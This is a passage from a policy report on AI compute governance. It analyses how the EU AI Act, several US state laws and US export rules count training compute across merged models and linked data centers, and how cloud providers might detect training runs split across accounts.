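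A law could also count gaming cards only when an operator gathers many of them in one place. If it already requires operators to register clusters above a certain size, it could include every chip at the site, however it is marketed. A building with 1,000 RTX 5090s would count as about 212 H100-equivalents on training speed, or about 420 on TPP, so the law would have to specify which measure applied. The cards alone would draw up to 575 kilowatts, so the site would almost certainly have a commercial operator able to register it. No household would come near the limit.

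Of these options, counting cards at large sites best balances coverage and burden. It would include cards that escape controls because of their product labels, without affecting ordinary owners. It would also cover some of the servers that contribute to networks like Pluralis's, if the companies hosting them were large enough.

The count would still miss GPUs scattered across homes. The organizer of a training run is a better source of information about these GPUs than their owners. Pluralis, for example, used a central admission server that checked each machine's hardware, recorded its associated account and issued credentials that expired unless the server renewed them. An authority could ask such an organizer for the run's total computing power without contacting the contributors.

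## How laws count compute when models are merged, continued or passed on

The organizer of a training run can report how much compute the run used, but a finished model may be the product of several runs by different developers. One company may train a model and release it, another may train it further, and a third may combine it with another model. Each company can stay below a compute threshold while the total exceeds it. Whether anyone then has a legal duty depends on which computation the law counts and which developer it holds responsible.

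The EU's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois all use thresholds based on training compute. Their wording differs enough that the compute counted for the same model can depend on which law applies, and courts could interpret the unclear passages either way.

### What the EU counts

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two levels of duty:

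- **Above 10^23 FLOP**, a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, usually counts as general-purpose. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier draft proposed 10^22.
- **Above 10^25 FLOP**, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

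Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its guidelines don't bind providers or the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission counts nearly all the compute that contributed to a model's abilities. Some items below involve synthetic data (training material that a model generated) or distillation (training one model to imitate another).

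| Counts toward 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The original training run | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Later fine-tuning (further training, often for a particular purpose) | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training any models whose parameters the developer merged, averaged or used as a starting point | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |

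Discarded synthetic data counts too. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must include the compute for all 100.

The rule on averaging is the most relevant to split training. Low-communication training averages the workers' updates, so the provider has to count every worker's compute, wherever the worker is. The guidelines don't cover contributions that a program like Covenant-72B's validator leaves out. The compute behind them probably doesn't count, because they never changed the model's parameters.

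Providers can estimate compute in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of chips by the time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed used. If the hardware is mixed or changes during the run, they can average the chips' speeds and add up the results for each period. The second is to use the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Either way, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgment. The true figure behind a reported 9×10^24 FLOP could therefore be as high as 1.17×10^25, which is over the threshold.

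### The one-third test

If a provider continues training its own model, or has someone else do so on its behalf, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. It treats an unrelated developer who changes the model as a "downstream modifier", who becomes a provider only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

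The Commission's indicative test for such a change is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Covenant-72B, that threshold would be about 1.6×10^23 FLOP.

A modifier may be unable to find out or estimate the original figure. In that case, the Commission substitutes a fixed amount:

- a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, if the original model has systemic risk
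- a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, if it does not.

A modifier who passes the test has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties.

The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. It expects few modifications to reach a third of the original compute at present. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities with far less. The Commission could still treat such a developer as a provider, since the test is only indicative,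 but the developer would have trouble predicting this.

### What the US states count

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines "frontier model" and "frontier developer" in ways that don't quite match. A frontier model is a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including the original run and any fine-tuning or other material modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is someone who trained or began training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on it. A model can therefore cross the threshold without its latest developer becoming a frontier developer.

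California requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward that threshold, but the law's definitions don't provide for adding together their compute. The definitions also contain no specific rules on synthetic data, merging or distillation.

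New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered developers who spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model into a smaller one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators dropped this rule before the law took effect, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments, which Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, aligned the law with California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives January 1, 2027, as the effective date. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced, uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

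Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It counts compute as the other two states do but defines a frontier developer more loosely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text, defines one as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Those specifications include compute from the original training run, so someone who continues training another developer's model could fall under the Illinois law but not California's.

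The New York and Illinois bills also define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so regulators there could argue that the contributors to a decentralized run are one developer and that their compute should be added together. California's chapter has no such definition, but an organizer who plans a whole run might count as someone who "intends to use" its total compute. The European Commission says that when a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

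### A worked example with three developers

Suppose company A trains a language model with 9×10^24 FLOP and releases it. Company B continues training it with another 2×10^24 FLOP. Company C then merges B's version with a separately trained model that took 5×10^24 FLOP. The companies are unrelated, they know one another's compute figures, and each sells its model in both the EU and California.

| Developer | Own compute | Model's total | EU | California |
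|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9×10^24 | 9×10^24 | Ordinary duties | None |
| B | 2×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 | Probably none | None |
| C | Almost none | 1.6×10^25 | Unclear | None |

B's training takes the model over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But B probably isn't a provider, because it used only 22% as much compute as A, and the cutoff is a third. A doesn't have to add B's compute to its own total, because B wasn't working on A's behalf. So probably nobody has to notify the Commission about the model.

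If B had used 3.5×10^24 FLOP, or 39% of A's compute, it would have become a provider. It would probably also have the systemic-risk duties, because the AI Act's threshold applies to every general-purpose model and the compute counted toward it includes the training of a model used as a starting point. However, the guidelines' passage on modifiers mentions those duties only where the original model already had systemic risk.

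C's obligations depend on how the Commission would treat a merge. If only C's own work counts, it falls far below the one-third threshold, because merging takes very little compute. If the other model's training also counts as part of the modification, the figure rises to 45% of the compute used for B's version (5 ÷ 11). C would then be a provider, with systemic-risk duties because the total is 1.6×10^25. The guidelines include both models in the total but don't specify which figure to use in the one-third test.

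With ten times as much compute at every step, the results are:

| Developer | Own compute | Model's total | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9×10^25 | 9×10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | None |
| B | 2×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Probably none | Probably none |
| C | Almost none | 1.6×10^26 | Unclear; systemic-risk duties if C is a provider | Probably none |

The EU's systemic-risk duties now apply to A. B is still below the one-third threshold, even though its own training used twice the compute at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk. This gap is less serious than in the smaller example, because A has to assess its model's risks throughout the model's life, and the Commission's reasoning implies that A should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. In the smaller example, A has no systemic-risk duties, so nobody has to make that assessment.

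California's law has the same problem at its threshold of 10^26 operations. B's version is a frontier model if its total includes A's run, but neither A nor B used 10^26 operations. A regulator could argue that B "used" A's compute by building on it, though this stretches the wording. New York's law would probably give the same result unless the companies were acting together. Illinois's law is the most likely of the three to cover B. A developer could exploit these gaps deliberately, but they can arise just as easily when everyone is acting in good faith.

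### Missing figures, distillation and double counting

**Unknown compute** particularly affects openly released models. The AI Act generally exempts providers from documenting a model for the authorities if they release it under a free and open-source license and it poses no systemic risk. Later developers can often estimate the model's compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, but only if the token count is public.

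If B did not know A's compute and couldn't estimate it, the Commission's fixed amounts would apply. In the smaller example, the limit would be 3.3×10^22 FLOP, and B's 2×10^24 would make it a provider. In the larger example, the limit would be 3.3×10^24, and B would owe systemic-risk duties. B has fewer duties if it knows A's compute, which gives it a good reason to ask A.

**Distillation** passes a model's abilities to another model without most of the compute used to develop them. Suppose a developer trains a model of 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 4.8×10^25 FLOP. The model then generates 1 trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 8×10^23 FLOP at roughly 2 operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on that data takes another 4.8×10^22 FLOP. Under EU rules, the large model's training does not count toward the small model's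 total, so that total is about 8.5×10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the parent model's compute out of a distilled model's total. A small model rarely learns everything the large one can do, and counting the parent's full compute would bring many modest models under the heaviest duties. New York's original test, based on spending, avoided this problem by excluding cheap projects. Now that it has been removed, none of the three state laws has a specific rule for distillation.

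**Independently trained experts** raise the same issue as C's merge, on a larger scale. Ten groups could each train a specialized sub-network with 2×10^24 FLOP, and someone could later join them into one model with a total of 2×10^25. If one organization commissioned all ten, the EU could treat it as the provider. If it only collected experts that others had released, its position would be as uncertain as C's. At ten times the scale, the joined model would exceed California's threshold, but the person who assembled it would have used almost no compute.

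**Double counting** can make a total too high. Developers usually average models that share an ancestor, since the parameters of unrelated models don't line up. Suppose four developers start from the same model, which took 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and each adds 1×10^24. If the four results are merged, the total is 7×10^24 if the ancestor is counted once and 1.6×10^25 if it is counted four times. Only the second figure exceeds the EU threshold. The guidelines don't address shared ancestors, but counting them once makes more sense because that training happened only once.

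Even when the compute total is correct, a merged model may be less capable than a single model trained with that much compute, because models trained separately learn many of the same things.

### Compute records and lineage disclosure

A compute record would be a short file that developers pass on with a model's parameters. For C's model, it might have three entries:

| Training | Developer | FLOP | Built on |
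|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9×10^24 | Nothing earlier |
| 2 | B | 2×10^24 | 1 |
| 3 | Developer of the other model | 5×10^24 | Nothing earlier |

Anyone could add up the entries, and a unique number for each would prevent double counting. Developers could apply the one-third test without guessing. Each entry should also give the estimation method and margin of error, which the Commission already expects providers to document.

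The record would be easy to keep if developers started it from the beginning. Some companies might not want to disclose their compute, but a figure rounded to one or two digits would usually be enough. The main weakness is that the record would be self-reported. A regulator can't tell from a model's parameters how much compute produced them, so it would need other evidence to catch a false or missing entry. Older models would also have incomplete records.

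Lineage disclosure is a more limited option, in which developers name the models they built on but don't have to give compute figures. It would suit small developers who know which model they downloaded but not how it was trained. An authority could then ask the earlier developers for their figures or estimate them, though the authority would still have trouble if an earlier developer was anonymous or had closed down.

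New York has a rule that partly resembles lineage disclosure. Under the amending bill, large frontier developers must file a statement with the state and renew it when a frontier model changes owners. The statement identifies the company and its owners, but not the model's ancestry. The responsible state office can add reporting requirements, so it might be able to request lineage information without a new law. It probably couldn't extend the duty to a company like B, which falls outside the definition.

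California could address the issue in its annual review of the definitions, which is first due by January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute records would help with both.

### A duty on whoever crosses the line

Records alone don't make anyone responsible, but legislators could place the duty on the developer whose contribution takes a model's total compute over the threshold. In the example, that developer would be B, under EU law at the smaller scale and California law at the larger one.

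This would close the gap in the example, but it could burden small developers. If A stopped just below 10^25 FLOP, a university that did a little fine-tuning could become responsible for assessing a model it had barely changed. Setting a minimum share of the total compute would help. With a 10% minimum, the rule would still cover B, which contributed 18%, but not the university. In a merge, a developer's share would have to include the compute used to train the models it brought in. A long series of small modifications could still take a model over the threshold without any developer reaching 10%.

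To assess the model properly, B would also need information from A, such as test results and a description of the training data. The law should require A to share this when A knows its model is close to the threshold. Otherwise, A could leave the hardest work to a company that knows much less about the model.

Illinois considered a clause that would have excluded the original developer from responsibility for an unaffiliated person's modified version. It would have covered the modifier if that person met the definition of a frontier developer for the new version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 21, proposed deleting the clause, and the engrossed text doesn't contain it. The clause would have clarified the original developer's position, but it would not have settled whether the modifier could count as a frontier developer because of the original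 developer's compute.

The most direct fix for models that developers continue or merge is to place the duty on the developer who takes the total compute over the threshold, provided that developer contributed a minimum share of it. Legislators should require compute records first, because a developer can't know that it has crossed the threshold without knowing how much compute went into the models it builds on. Distillation would need a separate rule, because the smaller model's total can remain far below the threshold even when the records are complete.

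## Adding up compute across data centers and customers

A compute record that a developer keeps about its own model is hard to check. Companies that rent out chips keep separate records, because they bill customers for the number of chips and the hours of use. If a customer rents at several sites or from several companies, someone has to add those records together. The first US rules, in 2023, treated each data center separately. Since November 2026, an export rule has counted chips across data centers that work together.

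### Clusters in a single data center

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports on large computing clusters. Until the department wrote its own definition, companies had to report a cluster that met three conditions:

- Its machines were physically together in a single data center.
- A network of more than 100 gigabits a second connected them.
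- Its theoretical maximum speed for AI training was 10^20 operations a second.

Meeting the last condition takes about 101,000 H100s, since each chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second (10^20 ÷ 989 trillion). A company with 40,000 H100s in each of three cities would have exceeded that total, but no single site would have been big enough to report. Developers also had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the training took place.

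In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Its definition of a cluster dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center but raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second. Sites linked by slower connections would still have counted as separate clusters. Covenant-72B's contributors uploaded at 110 megabits a second, about 2,700 times slower than that minimum.

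The Commerce Department had also proposed in January 2024 that US cloud providers verify who their foreign customers were and who owned them, and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Each provider would have reported only the training on its own machines.

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized either proposal. This removed the basis for the cluster reports. The customer checks were also based on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which remained in place, so the department could still return to them.

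### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues set out a broader role for these companies in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argue that cloud providers should protect the AI systems they host and also act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, in three ways:

- As record keepers, providers would note who their large customers are and how much compute each one uses.
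- As verifiers, they would check whether what customers report matches what happens on the machines.
- As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

According to the paper, providers already have most of the information they need. They can often use detection algorithms to tell whether a job was training, and calculating how much compute it used is mostly arithmetic. For example, a customer that runs 500 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their rated speed uses about 5.1×10^23 FLOP.

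Splitting a training run between providers makes all three roles harder. If the customer rents another 500 H100s elsewhere, each provider's record is accurate but covers only half the job. Neither provider can verify a claim about the whole run, and neither has grounds to cut the customer off for exceeding a limit. Heim, Fist and colleagues also stress that the scheme would need international cooperation, since customers can rent abroad. They argue from what providers can observe, and nobody has yet tried the full scheme.

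### The 2026 rule on remote access

The US government eventually added up compute across sites for a different reason. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't mention renting, so Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers.

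The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on November 19, while the Bureau was still inviting comments. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and gives the aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

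A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center if the supplier knows that the data center gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the combined TPP of all the chips involved). These are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers a company based elsewhere, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, if its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) is headquartered in one of these places.

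The Bureau decides each application case by case. Data centers that US companies operate abroad are not exempt, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The limit equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750 from TechCrunch. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, each with about the same TPP as an H100, would be 2.7 times the limit.

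The limit is also lower than the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025. The new rule formally repeals that system, which let exporters send a single recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without an ordinary license, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s.

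The new limit applies to computing capacity, and nothing in the published summaries suggests that the length of the rental matters. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for one day would exceed the limit, although it could perform only about 2.7×10^22 FLOP at 40% of the chips' rated speed. If it rented 700 H100s for two years, it would stay below the limit but could perform about 1.7×10^25 FLOP at the same speed, enough to pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

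### When data centers are "linked"

The Bureau counts TPP at one data center or across "linked data centers". WilmerHale quotes part of the rule's definition, which requires the sites to work together "as a unified whole". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) paraphrases the definition as data centers networked, including through digital links, to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unit.

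Suppose a Chinese company rents 300 H100s at each of three large sites outside the United States, and the chip supplier knows this.

| Arrangement | TPP that counts | License under the new rule? |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 300 chips | 4.74 million | No |
| Three linked sites, 900 chips | 14.22 million | Yes |
| Three sites that are not linked | 4.74 million at each | No |

The sites have to be large because an older rule could otherwise apply. The Bureau says its 2023 control already covers chips for a data center if a company from a listed country is the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. If such a company rented 200 of the 300 chips at a small site, the control could apply well below 12,000,000 TPP.

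None of the law firms' descriptions of "linked" includes a minimum network speed or a maximum distance. This is the main improvement on Executive Order 14110, because an operator can't avoid the count just by putting its chips in several buildings. It also suits the industry's move toward connecting separate sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes Google, Cisco and Marvell building networks for this purpose, since a single site may not have enough power or space. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart and presents them to customers as one cluster, which would almost certainly count as linked.

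It is less clear whether a customer's own software can link sites that are otherwise separate. Low-communication training looks like sharing work and replicating data, since the sites regularly synchronize one model. But the definition seems to describe how data centers operate, and the owners of two sites may not know that a customer is using both for one model. Morrison Foerster lists sharing resources, balancing workloads *and* replicating data, while Katten has "or". A split training run could more easily satisfy Katten's version. The Bureau could settle this in its final rule by stating whether a common training job is enough to link sites. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

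The law firms' summaries also leave some doubt about whether to add different customers' compute together. Katten advises data centers to track compute for each customer group, whereas WilmerHale describes counting the access that covered companies receive at a site. If five unrelated Chinese companies each rented 200 H100s at one data center, they would have 3.16 million TPP each and 15.8 million in total. The data center would exceed the limit only under WilmerHale's reading.

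### Intermediaries and what suppliers must know

The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a data center's customer is a Japanese company with no Chinese owners that trains a model for a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the compute counts if the customer is training models for a company from a listed country, taking part in such training or providing models to that company. Someone who contributes rented chips to a decentralized run for a Chinese company could therefore be covered, but probably only in theory, because eight H100s have about 1% of the TPP needed.

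A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. In US export law, this includes being aware that the use is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out, so ignoring obvious signs is no defense. Suppliers must also obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. Katten adds that the supplier can still go ahead if it first resolves the concern.

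If a data center begins giving a covered company access above the limit after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a license, even if it had no part in the original import. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this can affect chips already installed. Suppliers that ship without a license must tell the recipient about this requirement.

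These checks will be difficult for many companies. A chip supplier has to learn about its customer's customers, and sometimes about the companies those customers work for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators a right to this information. Katten suggests adding audit rights, a ban on resale to restricted companies, and the right to suspend service. Large cloud providers can probably add these terms to their standard contracts, but a small data center with one or two important customers may have little power to insist on them.

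### Services that already exist

Data centers that already gave covered companies access above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue. Counting from November 19, the deadline is February 17, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that those without one will "face future export restrictions".

The Bureau also says that the 2023 control has always covered some of these arrangements, which limits the relief the transition offers. It advises companies that violated the control to report themselves. National Law Review expects this interpretation to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, which had reason to think that renting was legal. Applying for a license may also draw attention to an operator's past violation, and Katten recommends getting legal advice before any self-disclosure. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition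 the new licenses would lift.

### Uses the rule does not reach

The rule covers chip rentals by companies from certain countries, not decentralized training itself. A French or American developer could split a training run of any size across linked sites in Europe without needing a license under it. The rule also applies only to data centers, so it doesn't affect volunteers who train a model on their home computers.

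The license requirement appears not to cover data centers inside the United States. It applies to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, and the Bureau describes the targets as "overseas data centers". A chip that never leaves the United States doesn't trigger the requirement, whoever rents it. The customer checks proposed in January 2024 would have covered foreign customers who rent such chips from US providers. It is unclear whether chips at a US site count toward the total when that site is linked to one abroad.

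The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting things, so software that generates text or images does not qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out. But the report describes only the intended use, and the same chips could train a language model, so an inspector would need some evidence of what the machines were doing. The exemption is also uncertain because, according to Katten, part of the rule's introduction says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a license.

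The biggest gap for split training arises when a customer rents from unrelated providers. If two providers each rent 600 H100s to the same Chinese company, each supplies about 9.5 million TPP, so the customer has about 19 million in total. Even if the Bureau decided that a common training job linked the sites, the providers might have no way to know about the job, and the rule creates no shared record for them to check. Each provider would need a license only if it knew about the arrangement or should have suspected it.

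Ownership checks have a similar weakness because they depend on documents that customers provide. The rule refers to indirect ownership and control, which should stop a company from qualifying just by registering a subsidiary in another country, but a determined customer could probably still hide who owns or controls it.

### Enforcement abroad

The Bureau's main power over a foreign data center is to cut off its supply of chips. That is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but less so to one that already has all the chips it needs. The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and mentions import restrictions and new license requirements as possible responses.

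For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the rule requires a license for the chips themselves, whatever their use. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt, but their suppliers must file monthly reports that include the quantity, TPP, destination and ultimate parents. These reports could help officials notice large groups of chips, but they don't show who rents the chips. Malaysia may collect more information. Its trade minister said in November, according to The Vanguard USA, that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

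A data center operator could also argue in court that the Bureau has claimed a power it doesn't have. The Bureau used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, and that Congress has not passed it. The Bureau's position is strongest when a supplier is about to ship new chips, because export law clearly covers the shipment, and weaker when the chips have been abroad for years and only the customer has changed.

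The rule is too new to have an enforcement record, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

### Combining reports from several providers

To find a customer that rents from unconnected providers, an authority would have to collect reports from all of them and add up the totals. Banking offers a precedent. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, counting transactions by the same person on the same day together. A bank can't see what its customer does at other banks, but the government receives every bank's reports and can compare them.

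A similar system for compute could use much less information than the 2026 rule. Each provider would report the identity, ultimate parent, number of chips and hours of use for any customer with access to at least 100 H100-equivalents. The authority would not need to know what the customer was training. To perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a developer needs about 2,900 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. A developer of that size would appear in at least one report unless it split the work among 30 or more providers, which would be expensive and hard to manage.

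Many of the customers in the reports would be ordinary businesses that need a lot of chips, so the level should not be much lower than 100. Officials would need a reliable way to match company names, since a customer might have accounts under several subsidiaries. Providers might worry about revealing their customer lists, and the authority would have to keep those lists confidential.

Such reports would have some of the same gaps as the 2026 rule. A company that owns its chips has no provider to report it, and providers abroad might not take part. The authority also could not tell from a customer's total compute across several sites whether the customer was training one large model, training ten small ones or running a chatbot.

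Even so, this would be the most useful addition to the 2026 US rule. The rule already requires suppliers to ask about owners and linked sites, so much of the information will exist. The Commerce Department could start with US cloud providers, whose customers the rule leaves out, and use the 2021 executive order as its legal basis for collecting reports on foreign customers. Collecting them on American customers would probably require a new law.

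## Recognizing split training from usage and network data

A customer's total compute doesn't show what the chips were doing, but cloud providers keep other records that might, such as how heavily the chips were used and how much data went in and out. Researchers have proposed ways to recognize training in these records, including training that a customer has split between accounts. So far the evidence for these methods consists of experiments on fairly small jobs and arguments about what the records should contain.

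### What a cloud provider can see

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, list the data that a detection system could draw on:

| Data | Do providers have it? |
|---|---|
| Number and type of chips booked, and for how long | Yes, they need it to reserve the machines |
| Network speed between machines, data entering and leaving, energy use | Yes, they use it to monitor their equipment |
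| How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Some do, and tools exist for the rest |
| The customer's code, data and training settings | No, because collecting them would violate the customer's privacy |

Providers also know the customer's name, billing address, and login IP addresses. With access to the code, a provider could usually tell whether a job is training. Without it, the provider has to infer this from the other records, at least until chips can produce signed reports of their activity.

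### Two detection algorithms

The first algorithm looks at one job at a time and compares three measurements with thresholds:

- **C**, the total number of operations, based on the chips' rated speed
- **R**, the number of operations per second
- **B**, the speed of the links between machines.

Seferis and Fist classify a job as "training" if the customer declares it as such or if it reaches all three thresholds. A job that reaches one or two is "potentially training", and an undeclared job that reaches none is "non-training". For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest setting the compute threshold (C) at 10^24 FLOP, since a developer could split a large run into many smaller jobs.

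The choice of R depends on how long a developer will wait. The paper assumes that developers want to finish within about 18 months, because newer models would overtake a slower project. It counts detection as successful if avoiding it forces a run to take three years or more, and sets R so that a run kept below that rate would need three to four years. For 3.5 years, R is 10^26 operations ÷ (1.1×10^8 seconds), or about 9×10^17 operations a second. About 900 H100s reach that at their rated speed.

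The second algorithm takes all of one customer's jobs that could be training and looks for combinations that might form a single run:

1. It adds up jobs that run one after another, in case the customer is passing a partly trained model from each job to the next.
2. It adds up jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, D.
3. It adds up combinations of the two.

The algorithm marks the customer for inspection if any combination's total reaches the legal limit or its average speed reaches R. Checking every combination would be slow, since 30 jobs can be combined in more than a billion ways. A provider could instead add up all of a customer's jobs first and look more closely only if the total was high enough.

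### Four accounts and a limit of 10^26

Suppose four accounts each use 4×10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.6×10^26. An account that does this in 100 days needs about 4,700 H100s at their rated speed. All four jobs are far above C, so the first algorithm labels each of them at least "potentially training". The result of the second depends on how the accounts are related:

| Arrangement | Largest total | Reaches 10^26? |
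|---|---|---|
| One known customer, jobs one after another | 1.6×10^26 | Yes, with the third job |
| One known customer, jobs at the same time, exchanging more than D | 1.6×10^26 | Yes |
| One known customer, jobs at the same time, exchanging less than D | 4×10^25 | No |
| Four customers with no known connection | 4×10^25 | No |

The algorithm would still flag the accounts in the last two rows for inspection, because each runs at about five times R. But an inspector examining one of them would see a job well below the legal limit, and would still have to find the other three.

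The first row works only if the provider keeps old records. The paper describes the algorithm's input as jobs that are running or booked, so the first job could drop off the list before the third one began. To cover an 18-month project, the provider would have to keep finished jobs on the list for at least that long.

The speed test also catches many other customers. The algorithm as written triggers an inspection for any job on more than about 900 H100s, even one that runs a chatbot for an hour. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide could run about 17,000 such jobs at once. Flagging a customer only when both the total and the speed are high would remove most of these alarms. It would miss only runs that take longer than 3.5 years, which are slow enough to be safe according to the paper. However, the warning would come later unless the customer had booked the whole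 run in advance.

Seferis and Fist argue that customers can't disguise a large job from the first algorithm, because they can add misleading activity but can't reduce the compute, speed and bandwidth that training needs. This is a strength of simple thresholds, but they would also cause many false alarms because they don't take into account what the job is for.

### How many providers, and which customers?

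The paper assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model, so sharing data among them would be manageable. Copenhagen Economics (2025) found many providers of compute for generative AI, with buyers using several of them and some newer companies growing fast. But that finding covers all generative AI work, and the consultancy says competition may differ for the most demanding training and that this needs more research. The assumption could therefore still be right for whole training runs.

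For split runs, however, the relevant number is the number of companies that can host one part. In the example, a single site would need about 18,700 H100s, while each of the four providers needs only 4,700. More companies can supply the smaller number, and still more could if the parts were smaller. According to Seferis and Fist, the precise number of providers isn't significant. It doesn't affect the arithmetic, but every additional provider has to join the scheme, and the totals are incomplete if one stays out.

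Providers also need to recognize when they share a customer. The paper suggests that they protect privacy by exchanging customer identifiers instead of legal names. This works only if a customer has the same identifier at every provider, so some central body would have to issue the identifiers.

Providers and governments can miss even a customer who uses a single provider. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services. This came to light only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Seferis and Fist consider sharing technically easy but politically difficult. They suggest that providers might begin voluntarily, but the paper gives no example of this.

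### The dispute over network traffic

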